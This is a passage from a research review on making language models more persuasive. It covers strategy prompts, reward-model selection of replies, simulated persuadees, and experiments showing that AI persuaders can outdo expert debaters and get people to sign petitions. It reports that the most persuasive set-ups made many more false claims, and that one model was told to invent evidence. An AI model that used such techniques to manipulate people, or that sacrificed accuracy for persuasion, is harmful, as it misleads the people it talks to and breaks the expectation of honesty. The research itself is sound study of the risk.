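Yu and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots and rate them on a five-point scale. The crowdworkers found GDP-Zero more convincing than ordinary ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The average probability of donating was 79% with GDP-Zero and 73% with ChatGPT, but these averages come from only 40 and 35 responses, so the difference is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

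### Synthetic conversations in many domains

PersuasionForGood covers a single task, and recruiting people for other tasks can be difficult. Jin and colleagues give the example of a father who wants his rebellious daughter to avoid conflicts at school. They had GPT-4 invent 13,000 scenarios in about 35 domains, suggest strategies for each and write the conversations. The resulting dataset, DailyPersuasion, has 76,000 or 78,000 conversations (the paper gives both figures).

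When GPT-4 played the daughter, it sometimes responded that it was an AI assistant and had no conflicts with anyone. Annotators found 96% of conversations natural and faithful to the scenario when GPT-4 instead told the story in the third person, compared with 84% when two copies of GPT-4 played the roles.

The dataset contains 229,598 different strategies, and about 97% of them appear fewer than ten times. Many, such as "highlight Python demand", describe what to talk about in one scenario. These are useful for planning a reply, but they can't show which general strategies work.

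Jin and colleagues used the dataset to train PersuGPT, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to list possible strategies, infer what the persuadee wants, choose a strategy and reply. The researchers then had it produce pairs of replies, and a second model, trained on the persuadees' lines, simulated how the conversation would continue after each one. GPT-4 compared the continuations, and further training made PersuGPT more likely to produce the replies that led to the better ones.

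ChatGPT chose PersuGPT's replies over GPT-4's 60.4% of the time. Human annotators rated PersuGPT's replies 4.35 out of 5 and GPT-4's 4.17. Most of the improvement came from training on the synthetic conversations, which raised Llama 2's rating from 2.35 to 4.19 without any reasoning about strategy. Adding that reasoning raised it only to 4.22.

### A longer list of strategies

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, kept the model's weights fixed and expanded its list of strategies from the ten in PersuasionForGood to 31. The additions, which include time pressure and door-in-the-face, draw on social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. At each turn, GPT-4o reads the list and the conversation, picks a strategy and writes the reply.

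Another copy of GPT-4o played the persuadee in 300 conversations, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the persuadee intended to donate. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded within ten turns.

| Strategies in the prompt | All persuadees | Persuadees set against donating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 8.1% |
| The original ten | 76.0% | 33.9% |
| The original ten, with descriptions | 70.7% | 24.2% |
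| All 31 | 83.0% | 46.8% |
| All 31, with descriptions | 83.3% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o rarely used the new strategies, so they can directly explain little of the gain. When the prompt described all 31 strategies, at least 84% of its choices came from the original list, mostly emotion appeals, foot-in-the-door and questions about whether the persuadee knew the charity. Time pressure accounted for 1.6%. The longer list may have helped by making GPT-4o less repetitive. When the prompt gave only the names of the original ten, it chose an emotion appeal almost half the time.

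Two annotators compared the replies written with the short and long lists. They preferred the long list's replies in 72.5% of comparisons and the short list's in 18.7%, though their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.375).

### Modelling what the persuadee thinks

A persuader who knows why someone is hesitating can answer the actual objection. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained small models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and the rewarded ones become more likely. Before each reply, the persuader lists three objections to its claim. A separate classifier estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one, and the persuader uses these estimates to write its argument.

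The reward depends on how much a second language model, playing the persuadee, says it has changed its mind. Because models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, the persuadee rates each from 0 to 4:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) ÷ 8

When agreement rises, the reward is the size of the rise divided by the largest rise possible. A rise from 0.25 to 0.50 therefore gives a reward of 0.33, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 gives 0.50.

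The training topics came from Change My View. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, shifted agreement by an average of 17.5 percentage points after training, up from 11.8 before. The average for GPT-4o was 12.5. Labels assigned by GPT-4o suggest that the trained Qwen model conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than before, without being told to.

The average combines very different results for different persuadees. The persuader's effect rose from 8.4 to 19.2 points against the model it had trained with, but barely changed against Phi-4, which it had not faced in training (21.5 to 22.0). This persuader had apparently learned much that worked only on its training partner. A version based on Llama 3.2 improved from 19.2 to 30.4 points against Phi-4, so the problem isn't inevitable.

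Ma and colleagues' "Think Thrice" system instead looks up similar moments in earlier conversations. Its dataset has 504 conversations, of which 404 serve as a memory and 100 as a test. Once the system has inferred the persuadee's attitude and beliefs, it scores each technique:

score = 0.3 × the model's own probability + 0.7 × the technique's share among ten similar cases

If most persuaders in the similar cases supplied information to someone who was unsure about cost, the system will tend to do the same.

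Qwen3-8B predicted the next technique correctly 39.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GPT-5. Expressing a view makes up 29.7% of all the labels, so always choosing it should score about 30%, higher than GPT-5, if the test conversations resemble the rest. Much of Qwen3-8B's advantage may therefore come from learning which labels are common in this dataset.

Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers play persuadees on topics of their own choosing. Five graduate students rated the system's replies more persuasive than GPT-5's in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to reason step by step, the students rated the system more persuasive in 42.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 more persuasive in 36.3%.

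### Models as persuadees and judges

Language models played the persuadee, judged the replies or did both in most of these tests.

| System | Persuadee in the main test | Main measure of success | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues | DialoGPT | Pledges, detected by a classifier | None in the test of looking ahead |
| Yu and colleagues | None; single replies | ChatGPT's preference | 111 survey responses after live chats |
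| Jin and colleagues | None; single replies | ChatGPT's preference | Annotators rated replies |
| Nozue and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini's view of whether the persuadee would donate | Two annotators compared replies |
| Han and colleagues | Three open models | The persuadee model's stated agreement | Experts read 100 conversations |
| Ma and colleagues | None; next technique only | Match with the label | Six volunteers chatted and five students judged |

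None of these studies compared real donations, or people's views before and after a conversation. Han and colleagues tested whether experts could infer the persuadee model's reported level of agreement from a conversation, and the experts were right 78% of the time. This shows that the model's reported agreement fits what it wrote, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

A model used as a judge may also be biased towards a style of writing. As Jin and colleagues trained PersuGPT on more of PersuasionForGood, its replies became more like those of the human persuaders, and its win rate with ChatGPT as the judge fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. They suggest that ChatGPT may simply have been biased towards the earlier style.

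Human readers can rank debaters differently from formal rules of debate. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 political debates among 13 students and nine set-ups of language models. Crowdworkers compared excerpts, and their combined judgements ranked all nine set-ups above every student. Under formal rules, where a speaker loses by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The formal ranking measures more than logic, because a model that readily concedes will lose however good its arguments are. The crowdworkers' ranking is limited too, because they judged other people's debates and the study didn't measure whether they changed their own minds.

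### Do simulated persuadees behave like people?

The most direct test compares models with people whose responses are already known. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* took 3,016 pairs of replies from Change My View, in which one reply had won a delta, the mark given to a reply that changes someone's mind, and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply changed their mind. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.178.

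The models also accepted replies at very different rates, about 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about a third for GLM-4.7, so a persuader's success rate could depend heavily on which model it is trying to persuade. The task is hard. A delta may depend on things the post doesn't reveal, and a person reading the same text might also do badly.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it substantially early on and then moved partway back. A judge model rated these conversations 80.0 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 64.7 for conversations in which a language model was simply prompted to play the person being persuaded.

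Moore and colleagues built a simulated persuadee that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The program splits each message into arguments and adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs they affect. A language model then puts the updated beliefs into words. A judge model gave this version a score of 81.3, although a high score doesn't prove that its beliefs change for the same reasons as people's. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulated persuadee changed which models ranked as the best persuaders.

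*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging check, in which the same persuader talked to people and to simulations of them based on their self-descriptions. A judge model gave similar scores on all three of its measures: 7.85, 4.81 and 4.94 with people, and 7.50, 4.47 and 4.77 with the simulations. Similar averages are useful for estimating overall performance, but could hide large differences in which people are persuaded and by what.

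Those differences matter most when a system learns from simulated persuadees, because it will learn to exploit their quirks. The models on Change My View gave more weight to signs of credibility, and less to emotional appeals, than the real posters did. In Moore and colleagues' conversations with people, persuaders who relied more on credibility changed beliefs less. The link was weak and the persuaders chose their own approach, so credibility may not have been the cause. But a system trained on simulated persuadees that give credibility too much weight could learn to cite authorities more often, even if doing so made it less persuasive to people.

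## Does prompting or training for persuasion work on real people?

Prompting and training can both make a language model more persuasive to real people, though usually by only a few points on a 0–100 scale, and neither helps every model. The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with adults in the UK. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political positions and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

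Each participant rated three statements about one position on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance that the policy would have good consequences. They then talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model was prompted to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. If the participant already agreed, the model tried to strengthen their support.

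Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as dogs or working from home. The attitude effect is the persuadees' average final rating minus the control group's. If the persuadees average 70 and the control group averages 60, the effect is 10 percentage points.

The researchers randomly assigned the position, the model and the persuasion strategy, so a persuadee's reluctance couldn't influence which strategy they faced, unlike in PersuasionForGood.

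Talking to a model was more persuasive than reading one message from it. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more than that. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained. But in a smaller, earlier study of US political issues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages showed no clear advantage over a generic one.

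### Eight prompts

The table compares the eight strategy prompts. The third column shows how much more or less each prompt shifted attitudes than a plain request to be persuasive, averaged over the experiments. The last column shows the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Difference from plain request (points) | Claims |
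|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, research and expert opinion, and explain them clearly | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Switch freely among the six other named strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain request | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
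| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about someone's experience | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the persuadee's moral values and argue from them | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask about the persuadee's views and listen before giving reasons | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt was the most effective, shifting attitudes by 10.60 points in total. The plain request, which named no strategy, shifted them by 8.34 points, nearly 80% as much. Compared with the plain request, the norms and storytelling prompts made no detectable difference, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse.

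Despite these results, moral reframing and deep canvassing may still work well when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the strategies may suit a machine badly, for example if people think an AI has less empathy. The format may also have put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because in a seven-turn conversation a model that uses several turns to ask questions has fewer left for its arguments. The storytelling prompt asked for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, so the model presumably had to make that person up.

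To check that the models followed their prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 1,000 conversations for all the strategies. The assigned strategy received the highest average rating under every prompt. No human raters repeated this check, so it may have missed clumsy attempts that followed the instructions but would not have impressed a person.

### Two ways to train

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning. They took conversations from the first experiment, leaving out those with the least persuasive models. They used a statistical model to predict each participant's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and personal details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained two open models on about 9,000 of them.

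This added only 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. One likely reason is that it is hard to identify good persuasion from a single person's response. Some people change their ratings a great deal whatever the persuader does, so the "successful" conversations probably included many in which the persuasion was ordinary but the participant was easily moved.

The other method used a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers built theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at different points and had GPT-4o predict the participant's final attitude from the part before the cut. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising its examples.

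At each turn of a live conversation, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The method doesn't change the persuader's weights, so it can also work with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

The next table shows the attitude effect with and without the reward model. The first three rows come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

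| Persuader | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The reward model added 2.32 points for the two open models together. The average gain for the commercial models over both experiments was only 0.63 points. The paper's headline figure, that training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, is for the small Llama model.

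That small model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model was only part of the system they tested. A specially trained GPT-4o judged 12 candidates before every reply, and the system depended on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need similar data and a capable judge, although an open model might now serve as the judge.

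The developers' own training made a bigger difference than the reward model did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe is the same size. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to tell which change was responsible. Personalisation, which means giving the persuader information about the person being persuaded, added less than half a point on average.

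### The arithmetic of choosing the best reply

Choosing the best of several replies helps only if some are better than others and the judge can tell which. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected gain from choosing one of k candidates is then:

gain = e(k) × spread × accuracy of the judge

Here e(k) is how far the best of k candidates lies above the average, in standard deviations. The spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness. The judge's accuracy is the correlation between its scores and the true values, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

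| Candidates (k) | e(k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a model's candidate responses shifted attitudes by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a perfect judge choosing the best of 12 would raise the effect by 1.63 × 2 = 3.3 points, to 11.3. A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 would raise it by 1.6 points. If the standard deviation were only 0.5, that same judge would raise it by just 0.4 points.

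The benefit of adding candidates shrinks quickly. Compared with using 12, using 20 increases the gain by about 15%, and using 100 by only about 54%.

The formula also helps to explain why the commercial models benefited less. If we simplify by treating each conversation as a single choice, the open models' gain of 2.32 points from 12 candidates implies that spread times accuracy was about 1.4 points (2.32 ÷ 1.63). In the third experiment, commercial models gained 0.80 points from 20 candidates, which implies about 0.4 points (0.80 ÷ 1.87).

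Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the drop may have occurred because commercial models write more consistent replies, so the options the reward model chooses between differ less. The reward model may also have scored the newer models' replies less accurately, because it was trained on conversations with older models.

All candidates at a given turn followed the same strategy prompt. Mixing candidates from different prompts would probably increase the spread, so the researchers regard their gains as a lower bound on the method's potential.

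### Do more facts persuade more people?

The information prompt produced the largest effect and the most factual claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations. They call the number of claims in a conversation its information density. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

Prompts that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive (correlation 0.77), but with only eight prompts, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all combinations of model, prompt and training, and 75% for commercial models.

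This doesn't establish that the number of claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and the information prompt also included other instructions, such as to explain clearly, use helpful analogies and address common misconceptions. Any of these could have contributed.

Some of the results also fit the explanation poorly:

- In the third experiment, the norms prompt led to 7.6 more claims than the plain request. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive.
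- The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. That would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained.
- With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet GPT-4.5 was clearly more persuasive.

The type of claim probably matters. A statistic about how many people support a policy can be fact-checked, but it gives the persuadee no reason to think the policy will work.

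*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Limiting how much an AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. The limit lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned more than their ratings of qualities such as empathy. Claim density also predicted which human persuaders did best. These results make it more likely that the amount of information matters, though a model that writes less also has less room for anything else that might persuade.

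These findings seem to favour the central route of the elaboration likelihood model, but counting claims can't show whether persuadees weighed the facts or were impressed by how many there were.

### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' average on the same sample of messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

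The most persuasive combinations did worse. The table compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven prompts in the third experiment.

| Model | Prompt | Attitude effect (points) | Claims | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Others | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| | Information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | Others | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| | Information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
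| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Others | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
| | Information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| Grok-3 | Others | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |
| | Information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |

With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about seven accurate and two inaccurate claims with the other prompts. The number of accurate claims was more than twice as high, and the number of inaccurate claims was about five times as high.

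Training the open models produced a similar pattern. The reward model made them more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did little to make them more persuasive.

The methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy", according to the paper's abstract, but there were exceptions. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. Among the open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Pressing a model for many facts, however, does seem to make it less accurate.

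### Did the false claims help?

To test whether false claims were what made these models persuasive, the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 points and persuasion by 0.73 points, though the drop in persuasion is within the range of chance.

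Giving the model permission to lie barely reduced its accuracy, from about 75% of claims with the ordinary information prompt to about 73%. Such a small change could hardly have affected persuasion much, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest model would be.

A comparison across all the conditions also gives no sign that falsehoods helped. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while each extra inaccurate claim was associated with almost no increase. False claims therefore seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion. If so, limiting them might not reduce persuasion much.

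The researchers also estimated how far someone could shift attitudes by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. In these, attitudes shifted by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.1 points. The persuaders made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of these claims were inaccurate.

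### Newer models respond differently

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether the information prompt also helps newer models. In August and November 2025, they ran two experiments with 19,145 participants recruited online and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The issues were whether the US should raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether immigrants living there illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

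They used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and compared it with a plain request. The next table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on its side of the issue. These figures count people who took a side, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Experiment | Plain request | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
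| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt gave no overall advantage. It made both GPT models much less persuasive, nearly halving GPT-5's effect. The evidence is weak for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt helped Claude and Grok. In August, those two models gained less than one point, and each difference was uncertain by about three points either way. Their November gains were larger but even less certain.

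The two studies used different models, countries, issues and outcome measures, so we can't be sure why their results conflict. Persuasiveness fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but clearly rose for GPT-4.5 and both versions of GPT-4o in the British study. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive can apparently make a later model from the same company less persuasive. An instruction to rely on facts may keep a newer model from using a more effective approach.

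The prompt also affects which model looks most persuasive. Averaged over both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in November with 18.7 points and GPT-5 second with 15.6. With the plain request alone, GPT-5 was ahead of Claude. A safety test that tries only one prompt could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a model is.

Chen and colleagues also compared the August models with campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots added an average of 20.3 points to support and a video advertisement added 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots added 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced that issue's advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so the chatbots may have been more persuasive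 partly because people gave them more attention.

To find out what the November chatbots did differently, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare sample conversations and suggest strategies. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 rated how prominent each was in 4,790 conversations. Naming sources and giving numbers had no detectable link to attitude change. This doesn't directly contradict the British result, because rating how prominent evidence is differs from counting claims. Rebutting the persuadee was associated with less attitude change, much as challenging the poster was on Change My View.

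Urging the persuadee to act, for instance by signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest positive link to persuasion. GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain request, which might explain its success. But nobody randomly assigned these strategies, and a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

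## Do models outdo skilled people, and do people then act

In typed conversations with strangers, language models now change people's views more than champion debaters or professional fundraisers do. They can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums. But the prompts that change views most are not the best at getting people to act, and most of the change in views fades within months.

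Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared models with people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The revised version is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The first three experiments measured attitudes much as the 2025 British experiments did, using ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. The researchers randomly assigned persuadees to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human.

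The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. All of them had the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

### Four groups of opponents

The researchers worked to find good human persuaders and make them try. They first recruited 132 ordinary crowdworkers as a baseline. To find more talented persuaders, they ran a separate three-week tournament in which 1,154 crowdworkers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI.

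All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote, and every other group had to argue for the same ten. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

Every group except the ordinary crowdworkers competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their results compared with the AI's.

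| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Average bonus per conversation | Preparation | Attitude effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | £12 | None | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | £8 | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £8.50 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
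| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters led ordinary crowdworkers by 3.6 points, and the AI led the debaters by more than that. The debaters had more skill, more money at stake and far more preparation than the crowdworkers, so it is hard to say what made them better.

No individual clearly matched the AI either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. That estimate is cautious because the statistical model pulls each person's result towards their group's average. Some caution is sensible, since a typical debater had only about 18 conversations. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. About 16 would have been so by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

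The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start.

Earlier comparisons were much closer. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, cites a meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between models and people. Two likely reasons for the change are newer models and the information prompt, which many earlier studies didn't use.

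### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers tried to remove the AI's lead in two ways to find out what caused it. First, they invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its prompt and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the persuadee. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written.

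The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

Hackenburg and colleagues say that coaching narrowed the gap, since the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. But the debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of that fall, so the rest must have come from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis of all three attitude experiments together.)

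The other approach was to slow the AI down and shorten its replies. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second, the researchers delayed each reply from one version of the AI by about 92 seconds and set a target average of 51 words.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

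target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, and the AI has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. Speed and length together seem to account for the AI's advantage in these conversations. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the effect of the wait from that of the shorter replies.

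### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit in more facts. The limits cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about seven. They also found the AI more human-like under the limits.

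Across the groups of human persuaders and the versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but this figure comes from a small number of averages. The human groups that made more claims also tended to be better prepared, and preparation may help in other ways, such as by making a persuader quicker to answer objections.

Comparing the restricted AI with the coached debaters suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. If the AI's loss of 4.2 points came entirely from making 12 claims instead of 37, each doubling of the number of claims would add about 2.6 points. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, so at that rate the restricted AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but they tied. Either the lost claims explain only part of the AI's loss, or the debaters had another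 advantage, such as choosing the fact that answered a particular person's doubt.

The researchers' own analysis also weakly supports this. When they included the restricted AI and compared persuaders who made equal numbers of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The results of coaching the debaters, however, are compatible with the claims explanation. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, a 54% increase should have added about 1.6 points, which is well within the uncertainty around the 1.0 point they gained. Coaching may not have changed their behaviour enough for the experiment to detect a benefit.

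Typing also slowed the human persuaders. A debater's 54 words in 95 seconds comes to 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at well over 100. To keep out AI-written text, the chat program disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers as a campaign worker sending text messages might. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. If the AI's lead depends on how much it can write, the lead could be smaller in a spoken conversation, where an AI has to speak at a speed people can follow.

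### Signing real petitions

People can report an attitude without acting on it, so five of the same researchers also tested whether models could get people to act. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, such as one to end the suffering of mother pigs or one to let asylum seekers work. They then talked with a model for two to ten turns. The control group talked about neutral topics such as recycling or fluoride.

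Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition in a pop-up window by entering a name and email address, which went to the petition's own website.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, talking to a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The models used either an information prompt or one drawn at random from a pool of 200. In the second, in March 2026, the models used strategies chosen to produce action, and the share rose by 19.7 points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates as about 21% without persuasion and about 40% with it. The new strategies may have helped, but the second experiment also used some newer models and different petitions.

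It compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images |
| Implementation intentions | Help the persuadee plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the persuadee as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge |
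| Anticipated regret | Have the persuadee imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the issue |
| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven |

All eight strategies raised signing, from 16.2 points for issue information to 23.7 points for the combined prompt. Each strategy had only about 1,000 participants, so even if all eight had been equally effective, the best and worst results would have differed by about four points on average by chance. The actual gap was 7.5 points, so the combined prompt probably does beat issue information, but the order of the strategies in between means little.

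This is nearly the reverse of the 2025 result for attitudes, where the information prompt ranked first, ahead of a prompt that let the model mix strategies.

The small differences between strategies also make it unclear how much any of them contributed. All eight prompts told the model to persuade the participant to sign, while the control group had a conversation unrelated to the petition. Some of the increase may have come simply from hearing about the cause and being asked to help. A group that received only a short, plain request to sign would show how much the persuasion added.

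### Why changed minds and signatures don't go together

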